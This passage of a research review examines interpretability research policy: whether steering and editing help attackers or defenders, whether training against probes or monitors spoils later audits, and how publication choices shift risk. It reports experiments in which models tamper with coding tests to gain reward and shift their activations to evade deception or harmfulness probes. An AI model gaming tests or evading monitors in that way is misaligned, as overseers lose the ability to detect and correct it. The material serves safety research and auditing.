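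Passing such a test leaves much unproved. Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful steering vector lets people change a behaviour, but does not show that the model itself uses that direction to produce it. The vector may combine several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model rarely uses. A behaviour may also have several causes, so disabling one may not stop it, and success on one set of prompts does not guarantee success on another. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them, and found that roughly half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported.

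How much intervention defenders need depends on what they want to claim. A company that wants to flag suspicious requests needs a probe that works on new requests, including ones attackers designed to fool it. The company can test the probe without changing the model, so intervention isn't the only way to justify trust in this kind of monitor. Galeone and colleagues' detector would be useless for making Gemma refuse, but a company could still use it to attach a warning to answers about things that may not exist.

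Testing a feature by changing it is much more reasonable for an audit. If auditors say that a feature makes a model censor its answers, they should turn the feature down and see whether the censorship stops, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with Qwen. Without this test, they can't rule out that the feature is just active whenever the subject is sensitive, in which case removing it wouldn't stop the censorship.

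These checks require some work on changing models, but less than a steering product does. A researcher testing whether a feature affects the output can change the feature and measure how the probabilities of a few words shift in one run, even if the rest of the model's text is gibberish. A company steering a chatbot has to keep its text fluent and its other abilities intact across millions of conversations. Funders could therefore pay for interventions as tests without paying to make steering more reliable. Open Philanthropy's condition "Monitoring, not steering" would fit this approach if it still allowed researchers to steer a model to check a result.

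### Who would be delayed?

Even if reading a model and changing it were inseparable, that wouldn't show that neglecting methods for changing models delays defenders more than attackers. If both sides use the same directions, the neglect could slow both equally. If defenders need interventions to check their tools, the neglect would hurt them, but we still wouldn't know how much it would hurt attackers. Comparing the delays requires evidence about how long each side would take with and without the research, and none of the experiments on detection and control measured this.

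Suppose attackers could work out a steering method from published probes in two weeks, while a company would need six months to make one reliable enough for its customers. If nobody published work on steering, that would delay the attackers by two weeks and the company by six months. But if the company already had a good method in-house and the attackers lacked the skill to develop one, the lack of published work would delay only the attackers. These cases are hypothetical, but they show that whether a lack of published work delays defenders more than attackers depends on what each side already has and can develop on its own.

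Shafran and Geva's results offer one reason to expect the first pattern. They calculated the best direction for promoting a concept in each of many passages. When they moved a direction from one passage to another, it kept at most about 40 per cent of its alignment and, in early layers, less than 10 per cent. A steering vector may therefore work in some conversations and fail in others. An attacker can keep trying, since one success is enough to get a dangerous answer. A company that steers a model away from such answers needs the steering to work nearly every time, so the company depends more on further research.

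The pattern could also be reversed, because leading developers depend less on publications than outsiders do. They have the weights of the most capable models and staff who can develop steering methods privately. If academics and philanthropic funders gave up on steering, these companies could continue, while outside auditors, the public and any attackers who rely on published code would fall behind.

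The effect of neglecting research on editing also depends on what attackers and defenders could use instead. Both have other good ways to change how often a model refuses, so the neglect might make little difference to either side in that case. Attackers who want to plant a false fact have no equally precise substitute, and they could lose more than defenders if research on editing stopped.

The claim is strongest when the danger is a misaligned model. Its overseers may need to suppress its awareness of being tested, or to repair a flaw that retraining would only hide, and there may be no human attacker for the neglect of write-side research to slow down. Kross's preference for control over inspection also makes most sense in this case. The main drawback of write-side research here would be faster progress in capabilities, but if reading and changing models belong to a single tech tree, inspection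 research should carry much the same risk.

A controlled trial could replace some of these guesses with evidence. Every team would get the same published probe for formality, and half would also get published work on steering. Some teams would have to change the model's tone in a single conversation, as an attacker might. Others would have to change it in nearly every conversation without harming the model's other abilities, as a company would. If the steering papers saved the attacker teams a day and the company teams three months, that would be good evidence that neglecting research on changing models hurts defenders more than attackers. If the savings were similar, supporters of that research would need a different argument.

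## Does training on a model's internals weaken later audits?

Write-side research on training on a model's internals could hurt defenders even if no attacker uses it. A developer with a good lie detector can run it on a finished model, or use it in training to penalise the model whenever the detector fires. If the detector doesn't fire after such training, that is weaker evidence of honesty, because the model may only have learned to evade it.

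Training a model against a probe can make the probe's later results ambiguous. Suppose a probe flags 90 of a model's 100 deceptive answers in a test, but only 9 after the model is trained against it. The model may now give only 10 deceptive answers, or it may still give 100, of which the probe misses 91. A detector that was not used in the training could distinguish these cases. A held-out audit uses only such detectors.

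The damage to later audits can be temporary or lasting. If training has only moved the signs of deception to a different place in the activations, the developer can train a new probe on the changed model. If no new probe can find those signs, the developer can no longer use probes to detect deception in that model.

### The dispute over Goodfire

In February 2026 this worry turned into a public argument about Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its co-founder Thomas McGrath proposed using these tools to choose what a model learns from each piece of training data. In his example, ordinary training on arithmetic worked through in a pirate's voice makes a model better at maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. Goodfire compares the gradient, which is the change that training would make, with the directions of SAE features to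 see which features the text would strengthen. A developer could then, in principle, keep the maths and reject the pirate talk.

McGrath warns that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the data still reward pirate talk and the model learns to produce it another way. He wants methods that leave the model an easy way to learn the intended behavior. Goodfire calls this principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients.

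Critics wanted to keep interpretability out of training and save it for audits. Some call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". One critic feared that Goodfire would sell such methods to the leading AI companies, which would then lose interpretability as a held-out test. McGrath suggests training with some tools and auditing with others. Tools used in training must use little compute because they run constantly, while an audit before release can use slow ones such as activation oracles and AI agents. He concedes that this is still hypothetical, and that tools built on the same assumptions about how models store concepts might fail together.

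### Nanda's four distinctions

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) defends this research but does not claim that developers should train their best models this way. He distinguishes several ways of using a model's internals in training, which he thinks differ in risk.

The most direct way to train on a model's internals is to pass gradients through a probe. The developer adds the probe's score to the training loss. For a simple probe, whose score is w·h, the gradient with respect to the activations h is w. Every update therefore uses the exact direction in which to change h to lower the score, whether or not the behaviour changes. The two-number example in the previous section showed that a probe's reading can change a lot while the model's text stays the same.

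A developer can instead use the score only as a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score shows which answers did better but not which activations to change. Nanda finds this less concerning than passing gradients through the probe, though he thinks it could still break the probe. One commenter guessed that reward is more concerning, because gradients would probably defeat only the probe they passed through, whereas a model trained by reward might learn to evade many probes at once.

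Researchers can also alter activations during training, by adding a steering vector or removing the direction of an unwanted concept. Nanda expects work on internals to be most effective when it shapes how a model generalises. Training tends to find the easiest way to score well, so a safeguard has to be very robust if the model can score well only by defeating it. The safeguard can be weaker if the model can also score well by learning something harmless, because it then only has to make the harmful behaviour harder to learn than the harmless one.

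Any of these methods can include regularly retraining the probe, which worries Nanda more than keeping it frozen. A developer who trained against a frozen probe can probably build a new one afterwards. But if the developer keeps replacing probes that fail, training may produce a model that no probe can read easily. One reader saw no reason to expect this, because if the model's activations had shifted in a way that a new probe could follow, they might keep shifting in that way. Nanda answered that repeated retraining puts pressure on "the property of being probeable". He also accepts that retraining would probably make the method work better.

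He also thinks the purpose of the training matters. Using a model's internals to get tidier code seems much less likely to spoil an audit for deception than using them to make the model honest. Every training target only approximates what developers want, including the behavioural targets they already use, and he sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently. He doesn't yet trust any lie detector, so he doesn't think anyone has shown that interpretability works as a final test.

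His critics replied that after training on a model's answers, a developer can still check its written reasoning, and after training on that, its activations. Training on the activations leaves nothing else to check. One critic also argued that companies should have to show that a method doesn't hide bad behaviour, but will adopt one that seems to stop it unless someone has already shown otherwise. Nanda thought outside researchers could easily test whether a method hides bad behaviour. He also pointed out that interpretability includes many techniques, so others could still work if linear probes failed.

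One commenter expected practical difficulties to keep these methods out of leading models for some time, but another thought the engineering would take a few days at most.

### Do fresh probes still work?

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested Nanda's worry about retraining. Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen passed gradients through a harmfulness probe to train two models that readily complied with harmful requests. They then fitted a new probe to each model. The table gives each new probe's AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

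| Treatment of a single linear probe | Harmful answers | Fresh probe, Mistral 7B | Fresh probe, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe training | Common | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | Still common | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Updated after every step | Much less common | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Replaced after every step | Much less common | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The frozen probe failed as critics predict. Its penalty fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. A new probe still worked, because harmful and harmless answers were as easy to separate as before. With the updated probe, the models' behaviour did change, and the probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees as it followed the model. When a set of sixteen more complex probes replaced the single one, a fresh linear probe scored slightly lower, between 0.84 and 0.87.

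The same method raised the honesty of Qwen3-14B on the MASK test from 0.47 to as much as 0.75. Fresh probes for dishonesty scored 0.98 to 0.99 after training, compared with 0.99 before. These results did not support Nanda's fear, except that some later layers became harder to read when the researchers replaced the probe after every step. But the runs were short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and Nanda was concerned about the effect of training pressure over time. The probe also provided no information about what a good answer looks like. The models almost never refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for fajitas, and many other answers were garbled.

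Training that doesn't use a model's internals can also weaken probes. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma model to prefer the less toxic of two answers. Probes fitted afterwards had an AUROC of 0.770 when a text-only classifier had chosen between the answers, 0.926 when a single probe had, and 0.992 when ten probes had. The text classifier reduced toxicity more, to 11 per cent of answers compared with 14 per cent for the single probe. This was one noisy run on a small model, but it suggests that the baseline for judging damage should be a model given ordinary training rather than an untouched one.

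### Gradients or rewards?

The clearest comparison of gradients with rewards supports Nanda. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied reward hacking in a coding task where GPT-OSS-20B could get a high score by tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem. They built a monitor from the model's activations before the model had learned to cheat, then trained against it for 720 steps. When they passed gradients through the monitor, it ended up missing examples of cheating it could recognise before. When they used its score only to adjust the reward, cheating stayed near zero in all three runs and the monitor still caught nearly all the known examples.

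But using a probe in the reward isn't always safe. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, gave Qwen3-4B a similar coding task and penalised it whenever a probe fired. Most runs still learned to cheat. At first the model benefited from mistakes the probe already made, and later its activations changed in ways that lowered the probe's scores by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nanda had earlier said he didn't know how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients, and this experiment showed that it can happen.

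A better probe, trained on examples of this cheat, suppressed it in seven new training runs, but the probe's scores still drifted down by 0.32. A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour would have called the training a success and missed that the probe had become less sensitive.

Wong and colleagues avoided the drift by dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. The model could still learn to cheat from answers the probe missed, but it got no reward for changing the probe's reading of its activations.

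Goodfire avoids the problem differently, by running the reward probe on a frozen copy of the model. It feeds the copy the text written by the model in training, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Changes to the trained model's activations therefore affect the score only if they change the text. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this method to reduce hallucinations (invented facts) in Gemma 3 12B. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims in the model's answers. The model then kept, retracted or corrected each claim, and other probes rewarded good retractions and corrections.

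Hallucinations fell by 58 per cent, mostly because of the system around the model. Only 10 percentage points came from the model inventing less in the first place. Inserting corrections as the model wrote made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for another 35 points, and the corrected claims themselves accounted for the remaining 13. The reward probes judged corrections about equally well from the trained model's activations and from the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might change this.

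Their task also gave the model little incentive to evade the probes. Wong and colleagues tried a harder case, in which the reward for writing biographies rose with the number of facts, so inventing facts raised the score. Their probe detected 68 per cent of hallucinations in its own training data but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged as the model trained, and even their improved design reduced hallucinations only slightly. The difference fits Nanda's argument about the easiest route, although these probes also differed in reading the model as it changed instead of a frozen copy.

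### Changing activations during training

Two well-known methods alter a model's activations during training without giving it a detector's score to satisfy. Both try to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad data, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, starts to behave badly in general. Casademunt and colleagues, including Nanda, introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. If d is a direction of length 1 for the unwanted concept, the method replaces the activations h throughout training with:

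h′ = h − (h·d)d

The model then has to fit the data without using that direction. Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues also published in 2025, instead adds a "persona vector" that pushes the model towards the unwanted trait during training, then removes the vector before release. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared preventative steering and concept ablation in nine experiments, each with data that taught one wanted and one unwanted trait. In one, the model had to learn to answer in French without becoming generally harmful. Preventative steering gave one of the best trade-offs among the established methods, while concept ablation did worse on average. The researchers' own method, which attaches a removable set of weights carrying the unwanted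 trait, did better still, but the margins of error were wide. They judged the models by their answers, so the comparison shows how well each method shaped behaviour, not how it affected later audits. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) notes that companies do not commonly use preventative steering to train their products.

An auditor who checks only the features penalised in training could approve a model that has become misaligned again. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu found 20 SAE features that controlled emergent misalignment in a Llama model and penalised any training that strengthened them. With a strong penalty, misaligned answers fell from 40 to 2.8 per cent, although 12 per cent of answers became incoherent. When training continued for more passes through the data, the misalignment gradually returned. A new search found other features in the same layer that could also produce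 it, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

### What to fund and what to check

Training weakens later audits most when it uses the signal auditors will rely on and targets the behaviour they will look for. The clearest case is penalising a model whenever a deception probe fires, then auditing it with much the same probe. Passing gradients through the probe makes the problem worse. Filtering training data with a probe, or running a reward probe on a frozen copy of the model, seems to weaken audits much less. Concept ablation and preventative steering are promising for the same reason, but funders should ask researchers to test whether detectors still work, as well as how the model behaves, before treating these methods as harmless.

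The good results with fresh probes depend on labelled examples. Toxic comments and harmful instructions are easy to collect, so a developer can replace a probe that detects either. Nobody has a large collection of answers in which a leading model strategically deceived its overseers. A deception probe is therefore much harder to replace, so it makes sense to be stricter about training against it.

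Using a different tool for the audit may not be enough. When Wong and colleagues trained against a language model that judged the text, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent. This shows that leaving a tool out of training does not make it independent of the tool that was used. But these judges read answers, not activations, so the result doesn't show that an activation oracle would fail along with an SAE.

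A developer could measure how much a method weakens audits before committing to it. One team would set aside several detectors and a collection of known good and bad answers, and keep both from the people doing the training. Those people would train two copies of the model on the same data, using the method that draws on the model's internals for only one of them. The first team would then run the answers through the original model and both copies, with each detector set to flag 1 per cent of the good ones. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 bad answers in the original model, 76 in the ordinary copy and 50 in the other. Ordinary training has then lost 4 detections and the new method another 26. If a freshly trained probe catches 76 in the second copy, the developer can replace the old detector. If it also catches only 50, the method has made the model harder to audit, and the developer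 should go back to the ordinary copy. The developer would need to repeat the test as training continues, because the misalignment in *BLOCK-EM* stayed low through the first pass over the data and came back later.

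## How do publication choices shift the balance?

A detector stays independent of training only while the people who train models don't have it. If its makers publish it, any developer can train against it, but if they keep it private, other defenders can't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) reason in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing a result helps attackers little if they would have found it anyway or cannot apply it. It helps defenders a lot if the result is new to them, a fix exists and the fix can spread quickly.

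Software flaws often meet these conditions. A programmer can usually write a repair within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and owners would have had to change the locks building by building.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the case of the locks. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting familiar voices. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases. Publishing interpretability research may help defenders more, because many of its findings concern flaws in a model, which a developer can sometimes repair. Shevlane and Dafoe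 leave out the general benefits of open science, so a paper that helps attackers slightly could still be worth publishing.

### The same flaw in two kinds of model

Suppose a researcher finds that a certain phrase stops a model from treating requests as harmful, and that removing a certain direction from its activations has the same effect. How much publishing these findings helps attackers and defenders depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight.

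| Factor | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Perhaps the phrase, by trial and error | Probably both, since they can study the activations |
| Can attackers apply it? | The phrase, but not the direction | Both |
| Is it news to defenders? | The developer has the means to find it but may not have looked | Often, because many who run the model have no interpretability staff |
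| Does a fix exist? | Usually a filter or further training | Only for new versions and for copies whose owners want it |
| How does the fix spread? | One change protects every user | Each operator has to install it |

With a hosted model, the researcher can report the phrase to the developer, wait for the fix and then publish with little risk. The researcher could publish the direction sooner, unless it would help attackers design new phrases.

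With an open-weight model, attackers gain less from publication because they can already remove refusals cheaply by retraining. They will also ignore any repair. But some operators are defenders, such as a hospital that runs the model on its own servers for patients, and they can filter out the phrase once they hear about it. The developer may not know who has downloaded the model, so a private warning would miss many such operators. The case for withholding a method is stronger when attackers have no good substitute for it, as with precise methods for planting false facts.

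Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that publishing does no harm because a rival will soon publish the same result. Every group could use this excuse, so Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking which decision a researcher would want the whole field to make. A funder estimating how much of an attacker's gain is available by other means should therefore include what attackers could discover themselves, but not what other researchers may soon publish.

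A publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it. Ideas help experts who were close to finding them, code helps people who could not have written it, and trained weights help people who cannot afford the training. A research team can therefore partly choose whom it helps by choosing what to release.

Sometimes researchers should withhold the detector itself. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that its makers built to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. When Grover's makers filtered its articles through their detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many of those articles. Someone trying to misuse a service that runs an open-weight model could similarly download the model and a published copy of the service's probe, then reword a request until the probe no longer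 flagged it. The service could avoid this by keeping the trained probe private while still publishing how it trains its probes.

### Who should see a result first?

Hobbhahn and Chan focused mainly on capabilities in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They proposed "differential publishing", in which researchers first show the riskiest findings to a few trusted people and publish the least risky ones widely.

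The ways of sharing a result can be ranked by the size of the audience. A private document goes to a small circle. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss AI safety, is public, but an unusually large share of its readers care about alignment. A preprint reaches academics, and a paper at a major conference reaches the widest mix of people. This order is only a rough guide, because social media can also widen an audience. Nanda's work on grokking, for example, circulated widely among academics after his thread about it went viral.

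Hobbhahn and Chan advise caution because nobody can withdraw a result once others have copied it. They also expect a few findings to have most of the impact, good or bad. Someone who has published five minor results without harm therefore has little reason to assume that a major one will be safe.

Publishing a paper speeds up safety relative to capabilities if it raises the productivity of interpretability researchers by a larger percentage than that of capabilities engineers. A reader objected that publishing must have this effect because so few people work on interpretability compared with capabilities. That would be true if both fields gained the equivalent of the same number of people. In an invented example, a paper makes 500 interpretability researchers 2 per cent more productive and 50,000 engineers 0.02 per cent more productive. Each field gains the equivalent of ten people, which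 makes much more difference to the smaller one. But if the paper made the engineers 2 per cent more productive too, safety would gain no relative advantage. A basic insight into how networks learn might help both groups equally, while a better way to label features probably would not.

Hobbhahn and Chan collected differing opinions on how much publication matters. A contributor who signed as Richard thought that publishing almost all of this research was straightforwardly good, and that the risks were far down the list of things to worry about. Nanda also favoured open publication. He wanted a large field that included academics, and feared that trying to trace every indirect effect on capabilities would paralyse it.

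If he could coordinate everyone, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would create a large group of interpretability researchers who shared their work freely with each other but not with outsiders. They would promise not to use it to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely.

A large community would struggle to keep a secret. If each member independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a result, the chance of a leak would be 18 per cent in a group of ten and 64 per cent in a group of fifty. Members would also have to trust each other's employers. One reader of the post pointed out that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities.

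Nanda thought that choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish it. If publishing a project would do more harm than good, the researcher could probably have spent the time on something more clearly useful. Casper also thought it was often best to avoid work that is too risky to publish. It seems reasonable to make an exception when a developer looks for ways around its own monitor, because the developer can fix what it finds without telling anyone. An outside researcher who finds the same weakness has to report it before the finding can protect anyone.

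### From induction heads to H3

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) presented H3, a language model design that is one of the clearest cases of interpretability contributing to capabilities. In a transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long requires about four times as many comparisons. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary that they update at each token. In theory they need much less compute on long texts, but in 2022 they were worse than transformers at modelling language.

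Fu and colleagues looked for the reason using tasks linked to Anthropic's research on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In one task, a model reads "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and should answer 2, because 2 followed the earlier "a". Two existing state space models got 86 and 78 per cent right on this task, but only 36 and 7 per cent on another that required recalling the token after a special marker. Attention scored 100 per cent on both.

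H3 adds what the older designs seemed to lack. One component stores the most recent tokens, another keeps selected information for the rest of the text, and the model compares tokens by multiplying signals together. H3 scored almost perfectly on both tasks. Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text. The table gives their perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better).

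| Design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| S4D, an older state space model | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another older one | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap between the older designs and the transformer, which suggests that the research on induction heads helped identify a real weakness. But H3 beat the transformer only when two attention layers were added, and an older design with the same addition did almost as well.

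Potts (2025) defends interpretability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* and lists H3 among the clear cases in which it improved models. He was answering the charge that the field had produced nothing useful, so he counts as a success what Hobbhahn and Chan see as a risk. In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that the induction heads research was a core motivation. Otherwise, they thought studies of particular networks had led to very few gains in capability. They warned that this might not last, because interpretability tools may have been too weak to help anyone much.

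Mamba, a later state space model, built on H3. *A Survey on Visual Mamba* (2024) describes Mamba's basic block as H3's architecture combined with another common component. In the tests reported in *Mamba* (2023), the new block performed about as well as H3's and was simpler. The large gain came from making what the model stores depend on each token, which alone cut perplexity in H3's block from 10.30 to 8.95. *Beyond State Capacity* (October 2026) examined why Mamba still had trouble retrieving earlier information, the ability H3 was meant to add.

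Withholding code would not have stopped Fu and colleagues from finding the weakness, because they needed only a description of what induction heads do. That description came from work on understanding models, so a rule that restricted only work on steering and editing them would have allowed researchers to publish it. This evidence does not show how long Fu and colleagues would have taken to find the weakness without the research on induction heads.

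### What to release, and to whom

Full release most helps people who have the skills to study a model but not the money to build the tools. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gave them a free collection of SAEs for the company's Gemma 2 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe its successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The licence lets anyone reuse the SAEs if they give credit. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* even recommends which ones to use for steering.

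Misusers probably gain little from this release. They could already download Gemma, and they don't need an SAE to compute a steering vector or retrain the model. McDougall and colleagues note that a full set of good SAEs is expensive to train compared with steering vectors or probes, so the release gives university researchers and outside auditors tools they could rarely afford to train themselves. The balance would be different if the company released similar tools together with the weights of a model it had only hosted, because misusers would gain access to the model too.

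Sheshadri and colleagues released the 56 models with planted behaviours that they built for *AuditBench*. A model trained to flatter its users is of little use to someone who wants to cause harm, and anyone developing an audit tool can now test it on the same models as everyone else. But because the planted behaviours are public, developers can tune their tools to them, and future AI auditors may have been trained on descriptions of them. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend keeping some safety tests in reserve for this reason. Benchmark developers could release most of their models and keep a few for blind trials.

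Companies can also publish a finding but withhold what others need to use it. The appendix to *Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives the number of a feature in one of Anthropic's models, labels it "Gender bias awareness", and shows how the model completes a sentence about a nurse at different steering strengths. Readers can judge these examples, but without the model and its SAE they can't steer with the feature or check whether the examples are typical. Anthropic loses little by withholding the model and SAE, but outside auditors have to trust its account.

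Withholding code and vectors protects much less when the model is open-weight. Anyone with the weights can compute a steering vector from contrasting examples, so a clear description of the method is nearly as useful as the vector. A complicated editing method takes more work to rebuild, so withholding its code would stop some unskilled attackers, at least until someone else wrote and shared a version.

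Anthropic has also let selected outsiders steer its models. In the demonstration *Golden Gate Claude*, it noted that the same techniques could change the strength of features related to dangerous code, crime or deception. In the application form for its experimental steering service, Anthropic offered only a subset of Claude's features. It reserved the right to monitor participants and forbade them to use steering to cause harm or get around the model's ethical training.

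These conditions make misuse difficult, and developers who get in can run experiments that the ordinary product does not allow. But Anthropic could end anyone's access at any time and for any reason. An auditor who wanted to investigate a feature outside the approved subset, or to publish an embarrassing result, would depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes a wider access programme for researchers who study safety and effects on society. The programme began in 2022, before Claude was on sale. Such programmes would serve the public better if someone other than the developer chose the participants and the developer could not remove them for unwelcome findings.

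Delaying publication helps only if defenders use the time. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay for software flaws, which is often about a month. A software company uses that month to fix the flaw, but there was no similar fix for the public's difficulty in recognising fake text.

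Warning the developer first works best for hosted models. The researcher can agree a publication deadline with the developer, which gives it a reason to act and stops it from keeping the flaw quiet forever. Warning first protects the public from people who would misuse the flaw, but it works badly when the developer itself is under scrutiny. If a researcher found that a company had secretly shaped its model to favour a government, warning the company first would give it time to hide the evidence.

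### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Barez and colleagues describe three attempts to explain how small networks carry out group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team offered an explanation, a second argued that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account. If the first team had shared its work with only a few colleagues, its explanation might have gone unchallenged for much longer. An error like that matters more when a company relies on the explanation to approve a model.

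Tools also improve more slowly when few people use them. A detector that works on its developers' examples may fail on long documents or in other languages, and a wider range of users would find these faults sooner. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that people outside established circles may never see privately shared work, and that researchers who cannot publish find it harder to get jobs and funding. A closed field would therefore recruit more slowly, which is a serious problem if it needs many more people to succeed.

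Keeping interpretability research secret most hurts members of the public who want to check on a developer, since the leading companies can still build tools for themselves. One of these companies could claim that its private tools had found no problem, and nobody outside the company could test the tools.

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues favour openness with some exceptions. They want researchers to weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-relevant behaviours, and to withhold those analyses when the harm is serious enough. They also want anyone who finds a flaw in a deployed model to work with its developer on a repair before releasing the details. But they do not think the possibility of misuse justifies restricting interpretability research itself, because open work lets others check results and discover failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

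Barez and colleagues also suggest that developers test their systems against attackers who know every safeguard. If a system passes, the company can publish its methods with much less worry. If it fails, the company learns that it was relying on secrecy, which a leak or a determined attacker could end. This is good advice for hosted models, but it gives little help in deciding which results to keep private, since they do not say how much potential harm would justify that.

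### How long can a secret last?

Withholding a method delays others only until they find it themselves, and AI agents may shorten that delay. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents try to reduce failures such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks in small open models. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, ran them and compared scores. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had also submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour for each agent, this cost roughly $130 per failure, excluding the cost of training the models.

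The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. It also involved no secrets, and the agents mostly used published methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals built on one established approach. On jailbreaks, they combined safety training with edits to the refusal direction, so published work that helps attackers remove refusals also helped the agents strengthen them.

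This reliance on the literature might mean that withholding still works, but the agents may have followed published methods because those were the obvious place to start, not because they could find no others. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4 per cent with the review, but the researchers ran each condition only once. In two other runs, they accepted only methods that a language model judged to be novel. The agents then produced methods that the judge rated as more novel than the human ideas, and these did at least as well on the scores the agents were trying to raise.

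Agents are likely to rediscover a withheld method fastest when they can easily measure success. An attacker trying to remove a model's refusals can count how many forbidden questions it answers and let agents try one change after another. A defender looking for hidden deception in a leading model has no such score, because nobody knows the right answers. Chen and colleagues tested only failures that already had benchmarks, so their results are stronger evidence that agents will rediscover ways to remove safeguards than that they will invent a reliable lie detector.

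Faster repair could make up for faster rediscovery, but only where repair is possible. Suppose attackers would need 180 days to rediscover a flaw in a hosted model, and the developer needs 60 days to fix it. If a researcher tells only the developer until the flaw is fixed, attackers have no time to use it. If agents cut rediscovery to 20 days and repair to 30, attackers have ten days to use the flaw, even though the researcher told nobody else. If agents cut repair to ten days instead of 30, the developer again fixes the flaw before attackers find it. The developer cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that misusers have already downloaded, so for those copies, silence would delay attackers by only 20 days instead of 180.

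Researchers could measure this time directly. A team with a harmless new method, such as a better way to steer a model's tone, could delay its paper for two months and give agents the same goal without showing them the method. The agents would need to run on a model trained before the team began and have no access to the team's files. If they matched the method within a day in most runs, holding back similar work would gain defenders very little time. If they had still not matched it after two months, a delay of that length could give a developer time to prepare. The team would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of agents, because newer agents may need only a week to match a method that took older ones two months.
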